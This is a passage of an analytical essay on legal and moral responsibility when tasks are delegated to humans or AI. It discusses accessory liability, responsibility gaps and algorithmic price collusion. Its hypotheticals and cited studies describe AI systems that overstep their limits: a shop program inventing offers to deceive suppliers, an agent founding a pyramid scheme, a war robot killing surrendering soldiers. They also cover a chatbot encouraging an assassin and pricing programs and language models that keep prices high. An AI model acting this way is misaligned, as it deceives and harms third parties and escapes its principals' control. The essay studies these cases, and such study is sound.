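An accessory need not know exactly how the principal will commit the crime. In a case from Northern Ireland, a man named Maxwell guided a car to a country inn for a terrorist group. He knew that its passengers planned some kind of violent attack, and this was enough to convict him even though he did not know they would use a bomb. Civil law similarly requires the kind of harm to be foreseeable, but not how it comes about. However, Maxwell himself had the range of possible attacks in mind, whereas a negligence claim requires only that a reasonable person would have.

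Courts have found it much harder to judge someone who helps with one crime when the principal goes on to commit a worse one. They have used three rules, which give different results in *R v Collison* (1831), where two men went out at night to steal apples and one attacked a watchman with a bludgeon.

| Rule | When the other thief is guilty of the attack |
|---|---|
| Natural and probable consequences | If a reasonable person would have expected violence to follow from the theft |
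| Foresight (England, 1984 to 2016) | If he realised that his companion might attack someone, and carried on |
| Intention (*Jogee*) | If he meant to support an attack, even if only should someone try to catch them |

Michael Foster, an English judge, stated the first and oldest rule in 1762. He wrote that a man who advises a robbery is an accessory to murder if the robber kills the victim, because killing is a probable consequence of robbery. By the time of *Collison*, English judges required more than a probable consequence. In that case, the trial judge told the jury to acquit the second thief if he had agreed only to steal apples.

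Many American courts kept a version of Foster's rule. In *People v. Luparello* (California, 1986), Luparello was looking for a woman who had left him. He asked friends to get information from an acquaintance of her husband, and said he wanted it "at any cost". The friends shot the acquaintance dead. Luparello had not asked for a killing, but the appeals court upheld his murder conviction because the killing was a foreseeable consequence of the assault he had encouraged.

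Critics call this guilt by negligence. The friend who fired needed a murderer's state of mind, but Luparello, who was further from the killing, could be guilty of murder just for missing or ignoring what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The *Model Penal Code* omits the rule, and California passed a statute in 2018 abolishing it for murder.

The rule has some merit in a case like Luparello's. An order to do something "at any cost" lets a delegator benefit from violence without asking for it, and a test based on intention lets people avoid liability by being vague. But a jury can take the vagueness as evidence of what the delegator wanted. If he saw the danger and did not care, he was reckless, and the law can punish recklessness as a lesser crime than murder. The rule is needed only to hold liable those delegators who never saw the danger.

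### *Jogee* and the difference between foresight and intention

English law moved back towards Foster's rule in 1984, when the Privy Council decided *Chan Wing-Siu*. Someone who took part in one crime was now guilty of a second if they had foreseen that their partner might commit it. This test was stricter than Foster's because the accessory had to have foreseen the crime personally, but looser because foreseeing a mere possibility was enough.

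Jogee and his friend Hirsi spent an evening in 2011 drinking and taking drugs, then went to a woman's house in Leicester in the middle of the night. Hirsi took a knife from the kitchen and confronted the woman's partner in the hallway. Jogee stood outside, hitting a car with a bottle and shouting at Hirsi to do something to the man. Hirsi stabbed the man to death. The trial judge told the jury that Jogee was guilty of murder if he had encouraged Hirsi while realising that Hirsi might use the knife to cause really serious harm, and the jury convicted him.

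The Supreme Court held that the law had gone wrong in *Chan Wing-Siu*. Hughes and Toulson wrote, "The error was to equate foresight with intent to assist". Foresight is evidence from which a jury may infer intention, and that intention can be conditional. Bank robbers who carry guns no doubt hope not to fire them, but a jury may well conclude that they meant to do so if anyone resisted.

Defenders of the old rule argued that the public needs protection from gangs, and that an accessory to a bank robbery has time to reflect, while the gunman may have to decide in a moment. Hughes and Toulson replied that nobody had produced evidence that the law before that rule protected the public too little. The gunman also had time to reflect when he chose to bring a gun, and many accessories get drawn into sudden fights.

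Negligence still matters in this part of the law after *Jogee*. Anyone who takes part in an unlawful act that sober and reasonable people would see as carrying a risk of some harm is guilty of manslaughter if it results in death. The court thought Jogee guilty of at least that, and a jury convicted him of manslaughter at his retrial. The decision mainly changed which crime such a person is guilty of, which is important because murder, unlike manslaughter, carries a mandatory life sentence.

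Since *Jogee*, foresight alone has not been enough to make an accessory guilty of murder in English law. The court kept one exception to manslaughter liability, for deaths caused by an overwhelming act of the principal's that nobody in the accessory's position could have contemplated. The article *Overwhelming Supervening Acts* argues that this exception has no place in the law after *Jogee*. *The Demise of “Parasitic Accessorial Liability”* (2016) disputes the court's account of the law's history and describes the decision as substantive reform, although the judges presented it as tidying up the law.

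### A crime without a guilty mind

Suppose the shop owner tells her program to invent rival offers so that she can cheat her suppliers. She is as guilty of fraud as if she had typed the emails herself, whether a court calls the program an innocent agent or a tool. If the program passes the job to a sub-agent she has never heard of, she is in Michael's position, and the extra step does not excuse her.

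Now suppose she asks only for more profit and the program invents the offers itself. A human buyer who did this would be guilty of fraud, but the program cannot be. The owner had no guilty mind that a court could combine with the program's acts, so there may be nobody to convict.

Even the American rule would not change this, because it extends a helper's guilt from a crime they meant to assist to another crime that followed from it. Luparello had encouraged an assault, and the thief in *Collison* had gone out to steal. But raising profit is not a crime, so there is no guilt for a first crime to extend.

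The gap is narrower than it first appears, because some offences require only recklessness or negligence, and wilful blindness can take the place of knowledge. If the owner discovers the lies and leaves the program running because they are profitable, she also can no longer claim that she had no guilty mind, at least for the emails sent after that.

When the machine plays Archer's role and a human commits the crime, there is usually no gap in responsibility. In 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. Krook describes how a chatbot companion had called his plan "very wise" and assured him that he could do it. A human who said this and meant to encourage him could have been guilty as an accessory. Nobody could prosecute the chatbot, but Chail received a nine-year sentence.

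Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts look for human fault in the design of the AI system. Courts would examine how the system pursues goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for care. This could help show what a developer chose to build or leave out, but it is weaker evidence of a user's intention. A program may pursue deception persistently without its user wanting anyone deceived, and a court that treated the program's goal as the user's would be assuming the guilty mind that the prosecution has to prove.

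### Krook's proposals for users, developers and hired humans

Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to found the company and run its meetings. The user is appalled. Krook concludes that the user is not liable, because they did not intend a crime, and that the developer is not liable either, because they did not foresee one. The hired people are liable only if they knew what they were taking part in.

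Four more scenarios involve a criminal user, an unidentified user, a group of users and a team of AI agents. For each of the five scenarios, Krook asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired humans would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on knowledge, intent or negligence.

This count exaggerates the gap. Five of the nine are for the AI agent, which nobody can prosecute in any scenario. One guilty human is enough to prevent a gap in the sense that matters here, and the unidentified user may also be guilty, even though the police cannot find them. Krook also relies on *Chan Wing-Siu* to say that a user who sets an AI to commit one crime is liable for a larger one of the same kind that they foresaw as possible. But since *Jogee*, a jury would have to be sure that the user intended the larger crime, or at least intended to assist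 it.

Krook proposes that users be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge, and that knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards become a new offence. The new offence would mostly apply to people who are already guilty of another one. Krook recognises that it would also apply to researchers who test the safeguards. It would not cover the pyramid scheme, because the user in that case did not bypass any safeguard.

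The first proposal does reach that user, but it could also convict users who took care. It is now common knowledge that AI agents sometimes lie, so the shop owner could become a criminal at her program's first lie, even if she had tested it, forbidden lying and read its emails every day. That is harsher than the rule in *Luparello*, which required an initial crime. Krook compares the user to the keeper of a dangerous animal under England's Animals Act 1971, but that statute makes keepers pay damages, so the comparison supports compensation, not conviction. An offence of running such a program without reasonable precautions would be fairer, because it would describe what the owner had done wrong and she could defend herself by showing the care she took.

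Krook would extend strict liability to the hired humans, and expects courts to develop a duty of reasonable care for people who are given work by an AI. Such a duty makes sense for someone an AI asks to accept a huge money transfer. It would do little to prevent the terrorist plot, because the person who buys the backpack could check carefully and find nothing wrong. Strict liability would punish that person anyway, which comes close to convicting Saunders's wife for handing over the apple.

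The proposals for developers are more promising. One draws on the Australian idea of systems intentionality, under which a company's state of mind can appear in its systems, policies and practices, even if no single employee had the whole picture. In *Productivity Partners* (2024), Australia's High Court held a college liable after it had removed checks that protected unsuitable students from enrolment. That was a civil case, but the reasoning suits a company that switches off safety tests to release a product sooner. A court can judge that decision, made before any harm occurred, without asking whether anyone foresaw a pyramid scheme. The court would still have to connect the missing tests to the offence charged. Poor testing may show that a company was reckless about fraud, but rarely that it intended fraud.

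Krook also wants strict liability offences for developers whose agents cause large-scale public harm, like those in English law for chemical pollution, but rejects punishing the AI itself. If a court banned one copy of an agent, its user could open a new chat and start again, and banning the whole model would penalise everyone who uses it lawfully.

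## The robot that kills surrendering soldiers: whether anyone is to blame

Even when a court can convict nobody, somebody may still deserve blame. Philosophers have argued about this for two decades, often starting from a thought experiment about a military robot. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines that an aircraft flown by an advanced AI, without human control, bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI understood the situation and had a reason, though not one that could justify the killing. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. Nothing malfunctioned, and nobody gave a confused order. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

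Sparrow argues that nobody could fairly be held responsible for these deaths, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. Soldiers owe their enemies very little, but they do owe them that someone answers for the decision to kill them. An army that drops this requirement treats its enemies like vermin. The relatives of the dead are also entitled to know who was responsible and why it happened.

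*The responsibility gap* (Matthias 2004) had already raised the problem for machines in general. An ordinary machine's manual describes what the machine will do, so an operator who follows it has control and takes on responsibility. A candle's user is responsible if it burns a house down, but its maker is responsible if it explodes. A machine that keeps learning fits neither case, because no manual can list what it will do.

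Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns a building's traffic patterns by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the system will eventually minimise waiting times overall, but it could not have predicted this wait. It also could not have removed such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. The designer has even less control when one program writes the program that performs the task, as some optimisers do.

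### Programmer, commander and machine

Sparrow considers everyone who might be responsible for the bombing and rules them out one by one.

The programmers are responsible if they were negligent, but the robot could kill surrendering soldiers even if they weren't. They may have warned the army that the robot sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted that risk. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming the programmers for these choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

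The commanding officer is a more natural person to blame. An officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible if a shell lands off target, because the officer accepted that risk by firing. Sparrow thinks this reasoning works for weapons that are merely unreliable. But if the robot really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence but don't determine what it does, so it would be unfair to blame the officer for the robot's choice.

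The remaining candidate for blame is the robot itself. Sparrow holds that a being can be responsible only if people could punish it, and that punishment requires suffering. A robot's suffering would have to matter to us enough that we would feel we had seriously wronged it if we learned we had punished it by mistake. No existing robot comes close to meeting this condition. An AI that had hidden what it knew from its overseers might look guiltier, but it would also fail this test. If a robot ever passed, its destruction would be as bad as a soldier's death, and there would be little point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

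Sparrow compares the robot to a child soldier. A child makes enough of its own decisions that its commander does not fully control it, but understands too little to be responsible for them. An army could declare the commander responsible for whatever the robot does, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control.

Sparrow thinks that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem only for a while, because battles are getting too fast for human decisions and enemies can jam the link between a robot and its overseer. And a pilot who approves a strike because an AI has marked the target as hostile is already relying on the AI's decision.

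### The argument in steps

Both philosophers rely on two conditions for blame that go back to Aristotle. A person is to blame only if they had enough control over what caused the harm (the control condition) and knew, or at least should have known, what they were doing and what might come of it (the knowledge condition).

1. A person is to blame for a harm only if they meet the control and knowledge conditions.
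2. No human met those conditions when the robot bombed the soldiers.
3. So no human is to blame.
4. A machine can be to blame only if people could punish it, and nobody could punish this robot.
5. So nobody is to blame.
6. An army may use a weapon only if it is normally possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. So armies may not use robots like this one.

Matthias argues similarly that no human is responsible, but concludes that because society cannot do without learning machines, it must find a new way to deal with the harm they do.

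The claim that no human met the conditions (step 2) is weaker than it looks. The commander could not have predicted this bombing, but may have known that robots of this type sometimes attack people they should spare. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, on the grounds that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance does not rule out errors, and so does not help settle who is responsible. This dismissal seems hasty, because we blame drunk drivers who know that driving drunk is dangerous, even though they don't know whom they will hit.

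A narrower version of the argument still holds. Suppose the army had tested the robot thoroughly and found that it attacked protected people less often than human pilots do. Suppose too that the war was just and the mission important. If the robot then killed surrendering soldiers, it would be hard to find anyone who had been careless.

### When somebody else makes the choice

A delegator often feels less responsible because someone else decided how to do the job. People have long debated whether that feeling is justified when the intermediary is human. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré describe a man who throws a lit cigarette into bracken. As the flames are dying down, a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, and the forest burns. Hart and Honoré say that the stranger caused the forest fire and the smoker did not, because a free, deliberate and informed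 act by a second person usually breaks the causal chain from the first. The Zurich students who were lenient with players for delegating an unfair choice seem to have reasoned similarly.

The philosopher Michael Zimmerman denies that moral responsibility works like this. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* quotes his remark that it "is not to be cut up, like a pie". Two people can each be fully responsible for the same death. If a man hires a killer, the killer's guilt does not reduce the man's own. The smoker in the bracken is less to blame than the stranger because he did not expect anyone to bring petrol. If he had dropped the cigarette knowing that the stranger was coming, the stranger's free choice would do little to excuse him.

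Zimmerman's view is better for judging blame, while Hart and Honoré's suits a court that has to decide whose act to treat as the cause. But neither excuses the commander. Under Hart and Honoré's rule, a second actor breaks the link between the first actor and the harm only if the second can act freely and with understanding. Sparrow needs the robot's autonomy to break the link between the humans and the deaths, but insists that the robot is not responsible. The law does not usually accept that combination. For example, Catherine Michael was guilty of murder although a child gave her baby the poison.

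Sparrow could reply that Michael wanted the baby dead, whereas the commander did not want to kill prisoners. That is a good reply, but it depends entirely on what the commander intended and knew. The robot's ability to choose for itself matters only because it made the bombing harder to foresee and prevent.

### Intention, foresight and luck

Many philosophers think it is worse to intend a harm than to foresee it as a side effect. This is the basis of the doctrine of double effect. In the standard example, one pilot bombs civilians to terrorise the enemy, and another bombs an arms factory knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. According to the doctrine, the second pilot may act permissibly if the factory is important enough, but the first does not. Critics answer that the same number of people die, and that a pilot's private aims cannot make a bombing permissible.

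A delegator who is surprised by an optimiser neither intended nor foresaw the harm. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, adapts an example from Elizabeth Anscombe in which someone pumps water that turns out to be poisoned. The person is responsible for pumping the water, but if they did not know about the poison, it is not clear that they are responsible for the resulting deaths. In Porter's own example, an army sends an autonomous missile to destroy a terrorist group's munitions factory. The missile destroys the factory, but debris contaminates a village's only source of clean water and endangers a hundred people. The army intended the strike, which caused the contamination, but it does not follow that the army intended the contamination.

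The robot's killing of the soldiers is different because it was a means of saving the cost of guarding them, not a side effect. The shop program's lies were likewise a means of getting lower prices. A human who chose those means would have intended the harm, but the delegator did not, since nobody can intend a means they have never thought of. Still, a delegator who cares only about the result and leaves every method open has failed to rule out the bad ones, and was reckless if they saw that risk.

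Two commanders might send out identical robots after identical tests. One robot never meets anyone trying to surrender, and the other kills forty prisoners. The commanders made the same decision with the same information, but most people would judge the second far more harshly. Thomas Nagel discussed this problem as moral luck. Porter adopts Zimmerman's solution, which is that the unlucky person is blameworthy for more things but is not more blameworthy. The forty deaths therefore don't affect whether sending the robots was careless. If it was, the commander whose robot killed nobody deserves just as much blame as the other.

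### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

We blame a drunk driver who hits someone even if he was too drunk to control the car, because he was sober when he began drinking and knew he would be driving home. Philosophers call this tracing. Tracing seems to answer Sparrow easily, since the commander controlled the decision to send the robot, even though the bombing was outside the commander's control.

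Manuel Vargas objected in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that the earlier choice often fails the knowledge condition as well. In one of his examples, Jeff decides at fifteen to become a jerk because jerks seem to be popular, and he succeeds. Many years later, as a manager, he has to lay people off. He does it rudely and without a thought for their feelings, because by then this comes naturally to him. Most of us would blame Jeff. But at fifteen he could hardly have foreseen the layoffs, so there is no earlier moment when he knowingly brought about the way he handled them. Either Jeff deserves less blame than we thought, or people can be to blame for things they had no way of foreseeing.

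John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that Vargas describes the outcome too precisely. Young Jeff could not have foreseen the layoffs, but he could have foreseen that being a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. The House of Lords reasoned similarly about the boy burned by the paraffin lamp. Both arguments share a weakness, because somebody has to decide how broadly to describe the harm. Fischer and Tognazzini's reply still works fairly well for the robot. Killing people who are trying to surrender is one of the first things anyone should worry about when arming a machine, so a commander who never asked about it can be to blame without having foreseen this particular column of soldiers.

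But the decision that tracing leads back to may have been a good one. If the tests were thorough and the risk was low, there was no earlier fault.

### Porter's test for delegators

Porter denies that a person must have had control and knowledge at the time of the harm (step 1). Porter distinguishes two senses of "responsible" that are often confused. In one sense, the harm is attributable to someone, so that others may fairly ask them to justify their part in it. In the other, they are to blame for it.

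Porter argues that because a delegator starts a task and authorises a proxy to do it in their place, the results are as attributable to the delegator as if they had acted personally. For an autonomous system, this applies to the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approved the system and the engineers who set its limits. They share the responsibility even if the harm was unforeseen.

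To escape blame as well, they must first not have been negligent. Second, they must have considered the ethics of the risk, for example whether the people exposed to it also benefit from it. Third, their purpose must have been good enough to justify imposing the risk. Porter applies these tests to Jacinta, whose self-driving car is taking her to the supermarket. Stripes of shadow from trees make the sensors slow to detect a child running into the road, and the car hits and injures the child. If Jacinta used the car only because she enjoys her new toy, she is partly to blame, even if she was careful. If she chose it because it is safer or pollutes less, she may not be.

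This is a very demanding standard. People who drive ordinary cars to the supermarket also endanger pedestrians for their own convenience, and few of us blame them for accidents they took care to avoid. Porter thinks machines impose a special kind of risk because they may do surprising things and their users cannot directly control them. But if the car drives more safely than Jacinta does, pedestrians are better off when she uses it, whatever her motive.

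The claim about attribution also needs a limit. A client who authorises a lawyer to win a case has not authorised bribery, and a commander who authorises attacks on the enemy has not authorised the killing of prisoners. The comparison between delegating and acting personally is hardest to accept when the proxy acts this far outside its task.

The test of purpose is still useful to anyone approving an optimiser, because they can ask beforehand whether the goal is worth the risk of a bad method, even though they cannot know which methods the optimiser will find. Porter also accepts that nobody is to blame when a careful decision made for a good enough reason leads to harm. The army in the hard case might therefore well be blameless, although it would still have to answer for the deaths.

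### Too many people responsible

Kiener argues that the real trouble with AI is an abundance of responsibility. Kiener uses "responsibility" to mean answerability: others can properly ask an answerable person to explain and justify what they did. A person is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if they did nothing wrong.

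In Bernard Williams's example, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would be disrespecting them. He owes them some answer, even if it is only that he did his best and could not stop in time. Kiener supports this with John Gardner's idea that a reason we fail to act on becomes a reason to do the next best thing. For example, a parent who fails to take the children to the beach today, despite having good reason to, has reason to take them tomorrow.

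With AI, many people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but the software sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Carol and Dan are both answerable, and in a real case testers, regulators, interface designers and safety consultants might be too. Holding all of them answerable would be impractical, and picking out a few would be unfair. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position can solve this by volunteering to take responsibility.

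The dilemma is less severe than it seems. Kiener accepts that people who contributed more may have a stronger obligation to answer, and that it may be right to approach them first. So an injured person who starts with the manufacturer is not choosing arbitrarily.

The more serious difficulty is that people can be answerable without being to blame, so Kiener could be right about Carol and Dan even if Sparrow is right that nobody is to blame. Kiener sees this and asks what blame would add once people reliably answer for the harm they help to cause. Perhaps it would not add much after a car accident, but in the case of a massacre of prisoners, Sparrow can reply that armies would fight very differently if nobody could be prosecuted for war crimes.

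### Control gaps instead of responsibility gaps

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think the idea of a responsibility gap contradicts itself. They define such a gap as a case in which blame is fitting but no human can be blamed. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone. But there can be a reason to do something only if doing it is possible. So wherever blame is fitting, it must be possible to blame someone, and there is no gap.

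Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also explain why responsibility gaps seem to exist. People see a terrible outcome and assume that someone must be to blame, when it may have been an accident. Or they overlook the designers, manufacturers and regulators who made the system's actions possible and may be indirectly to blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks also object to Sparrow's comparison with a human pilot. They think a young child would be a better comparison, and we do not conclude that there is a responsibility gap when a young child does something terrible.

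The logical argument does not really weaken Sparrow's argument, which does not depend on blame being fitting. Sparrow needs only the claim that a just war requires someone who can be held responsible (step 6), and one can say without contradiction that this requirement has not been met. The comparison with a child also helps Sparrow, who uses child soldiers to show what is wrong with sending such fighters into battle. Even if we do not blame a child soldier, we think nobody should have armed the child.

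Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are more persuasive about what to discuss instead. They say an agent has a control gap when the control it has "falls short of the moral control it should have or emulate", meaning that it responds to moral considerations, or acts as if it did, less reliably than it should. A drunk driver has a control gap because he exposes others to an unacceptable risk, but a careful driver dazzled by the sun does not, even if she hits someone. The people who design, build and regulate a machine have a duty to make sure it has no such gap, for example through safety engineering or by giving humans meaningful control over it.

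This moves the question to before deployment, when people can still act on it. The army can ask how often the robot would attack people who are surrendering and whether that is acceptable. But someone has to decide what is acceptable, and the standard may be stricter for machines than for people, as Veluwenkamp and Hindriks suggest. Blame also still depends on knowledge. If no reasonable test would have revealed a control gap, the engineers have a good excuse for failing to close it.

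### Accepting responsibility without fault

Some philosophers look for a person who should accept responsibility whether or not they did anything wrong. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that someone of high rank agree in advance to answer for whatever the robot does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office. The officer's consent at least partly answers Sparrow's worry about unfairness to the commander.

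Because such an officer consented, it would be fair to expect them to resign, face the relatives and give up a pension. But consent can't make the officer guilty. Joel Feinberg pointed out that guilt, unlike liability, cannot pass from one person to another, and it would be unjust to imprison an officer for a war crime if they had done nothing wrong, whatever they had signed. An army might also welcome a volunteer to blame, since people would then pay less attention to those who chose and tested the weapon.

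Trystan Goetze argued in 2022 that computing professionals ought to take responsibility for the systems they design, even when they are not to blame for the harm. Goetze's reason is that these professionals are closely bound up with what they have made, which Goetze calls moral entanglement. Similarly, a parent might apologise to a neighbour for a window that their child has broken. The parent may have supervised the child well, but it would be odd for them to react as a passer-by would. Goetze can accept that nobody is to blame (step 5) and still hold that the designers have something to do. Vicarious liability is similar in that it makes employers liable for wrongs their employees commit at work, even when the employers are not at fault.

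A more recent reply, *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* (2026), compares AI systems with older artificial agents, including Talos and the Golem of myth and early mechanical automata. It finds that they share features including limited autonomy, delegated authority, a way to override the agent and dependence on human oversight. It concludes that AI's ethical failures are failures of governance, and that responsibility lies "unambiguously in human actors and institutions". The comparison supports a duty to build in an override and to use it, so a maker who leaves one out is at fault. But a maker who includes one may still be unable to stop a bombing that takes two seconds, and the history of automata does not show that this maker is to blame.

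The Irish Times (2023) reported Matthias's view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules. But these companies and people would be escaping responsibility they do have, which would be a problem even if every philosophical gap were closed.

### Whether some gaps are welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that machines can create responsibility gaps but denies that this is always bad. Some moral choices are tragic because a person will fail someone whatever they do. A doctor with two dying patients, aged 80 and 50, may have the time and equipment to save only one. The doctor may have good reasons for choosing the younger patient, but still has to live with the other's death.

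Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, hand it to someone else, or make it and bear the psychological burden. Handing it to another human only moves the burden, but handing it to a machine may reduce the total, since the machine does not suffer from having chosen. We get that benefit only if we resist the urge to hold a human responsible for the machine's choice.

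Danaher claims only that some gaps are welcome some of the time. The argument works best where every option is bad and a decent person could have made the machine's choice. It doesn't fit the killing of the surrendering soldiers, because the army had no competing duty to kill them. The shop owner whose program lied to suppliers faced no tragic choice either. Even in the hospital, somebody has to decide which factors the machine should use to rank patients, and that person can hardly hand the whole burden of the choice to the machine.

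### What people owe when nobody is to blame

"Responsibility gap" can mean several things. Danaher cites a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that distinguishes between a culpability gap (nobody to blame), an accountability gap (nobody to give a public account of the harm) and a compensation gap (nobody to pay for it). Any of these gaps can occur without the others because the duties involved have different grounds.

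A person is to blame only if they chose badly, or failed to think when they should have, and had enough control and knowledge to do better. A duty to explain requires much less. The lorry driver has this duty because he was driving, and the army has it because it sent the robot. The soldiers' families can ask why the army used this weapon, what the tests showed and who approved it, and the army owes them an answer even if every decision turns out to have been reasonable. Often nobody can tell whether anyone was at fault until the army answers.

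An apology need not admit guilt. When the lorry driver tells the parents that he is sorry, he acknowledges that he killed their child, and they can accept his apology without thinking that he drove badly. A company's lawyers may advise against such an apology in case a court treats it as an admission, so the risk of legal liability can discourage the company from fulfilling a moral duty.

Repair is the easiest of these duties to pass on. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to spread the cost of accidents that were nobody's fault. An insurer can pay the families as well as the army can, but it cannot explain the decision to deploy the robot or apologise for it on the army's behalf. Repair can also include changing or withdrawing the weapon, which only those who control it can do.

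People who were blameless when the harm happened can become blameworthy for what they do next. A driver who did not wrong the parents by hitting their child does wrong them if he then walks away from them. An army likewise wrongs the families if it refuses to explain the bombing. If it then sends the robot out again unchanged, it can no longer plead ignorance of what the robot may do to people who surrender.

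## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Sparrow's robot was imaginary, but many businesses already let programs set their prices. Economists have found that these programs can settle on prices well above the competitive level even when their owners told them only to seek profit. Customers then pay too much, and it is hard to find anyone who did something wrong.

### Two programs in a simulated market

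In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues gave each of two competing sellers a simple learning program. The sellers' products were similar but not identical, and each unit cost 1 to make. In every period, the two programs simultaneously each picked one of 15 prices, and the cheaper seller sold more. If the sellers cared only about the current period, both would charge the competitive price of about 1.47, at which neither could gain by changing its price alone. A monopolist who owned both sellers would charge about 1.92.

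The programs used Q-learning, a method that works by filling in a table of estimates. Each program could see the two prices from the previous period, which makes 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations, and it had 15 prices to choose from in each. So its table had 3,375 entries, each estimating the present and future profit from charging a particular price in a particular situation. After every period the program revised the entry it had just used:

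new estimate = 0.85 × old estimate + 0.15 × (profit just earned + 0.95 × best estimate in the new situation)

At first the programs chose prices at random to test what each one led to. They did this less and less, until they almost always charged the price with the highest estimate. They could not communicate, had no instruction to cooperate, and began with no information about the market.

Calvano and colleagues ran the simulation 1,000 times. Profits averaged 85 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. The figure was 64 per cent with three sellers and 56 per cent with four.

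To see why neither program undercut the other, the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. The other usually cut its price in the next period, and both then returned to their earlier prices, in most cases within five to seven periods. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the second program cut its price to about 1.54. The forced cut reduced the seller's profits over time in more than 95 per cent of cases, typically by 3 or 4 per cent. Economists call the second program's kind of response punishment, and human cartels use it to stop members from cheating. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish a price cut, and they priced close to the competitive level.

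### Whether the programs really punish price cuts

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of programs and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then switched off the learning and tested the finished programs further. The results suggest a different explanation.

| Test | What happened |
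|---|---|
| Force one program to cut its price for one period | The other lowered its price in 1,013 of 1,024 pairs |
| Force one program to raise its price to the monopoly level | The other lowered its price in 960 of 1,024 pairs |
| Face a program with a scripted rival that keeps its price high until someone undercuts it, then charges the competitive price for ever | 77% of programs undercut it within four periods |
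| Match programs that had trained with different partners | Prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level |

A cartel member has little reason to retaliate against a rival for raising its price. In about nine pairs out of ten, every possible combination of prices led back to the same outcome, so the programs would have returned to it after any disturbance. The researchers also calculated the best plan for each program against its partner's finished table, and found that following it would have raised profits by 17.5 per cent on average. Prices stayed high because the programs stopped experimenting before they found these more profitable plans.

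Calvano and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They pointed out that after a small price cut both programs cut much further, which they thought a system drifting mechanically back to rest would not do. This counts against simple drift, but a table that sets a low price after almost any disturbance would produce the same cuts, and the response to price rises suggests that many of these tables do this.

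Economists distinguish genuine collusion, which punishment sustains, from spurious collusion, in which the programs merely fail to find a profitable price cut, as *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes. The paper also proves that Q-learning sellers can lock in high prices once they stop experimenting. Newer programs may be better at genuine collusion. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) used a more advanced learning method and found that punishment made one-period price cuts unprofitable in 36 per cent of simulations. In the others, the profitable cuts usually gained only hundredths of a per cent.

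Customers pay the same inflated price under either explanation, but the remedy depends on which is correct. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) accepts the punishment explanation and proposes to detect and dismantle the punishments. If Lopes de Moraes and De Losso are right, many of these programs have no punishments to detect.

### Petrol stations and language models

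For several years, the standard objection was that the programs learned too slowly to matter. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle down, which is 97 years if prices change every hour. Frick's programs could reach high prices within 50,000 periods, or just under six years at the same rate. A seller can train a program in a simulation first, but the program may then fail to keep prices high when it competes with one it didn't train with.

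It is also unclear how many sellers use such programs. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found no evidence that Q-learning in particular was widespread. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a survey in which 27 per cent of companies selling repricing software said their programs were self-learning.

The best-known evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues did not know which stations had bought the software, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in how stations set prices, such as more frequent adjustments. Profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software, but only if they had competitors nearby. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted it. One would expect this pattern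 if the software weakened competition, since software that only helped stations judge demand should also have helped those without rivals. The researchers could not inspect the programs, so they could not tell whether the programs punished price cuts, or even whether they learned.

Language models avoid slow learning because they are already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, used GPT-4 to set prices for both sellers in a market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. They told each model to maximise its user's long-run profit and gave it the recent prices and its own sales. Unlike the models that formed cartels in Andon Labs' simulation, these could communicate only through their prices. Prices still rose above the competitive level within 300 periods.

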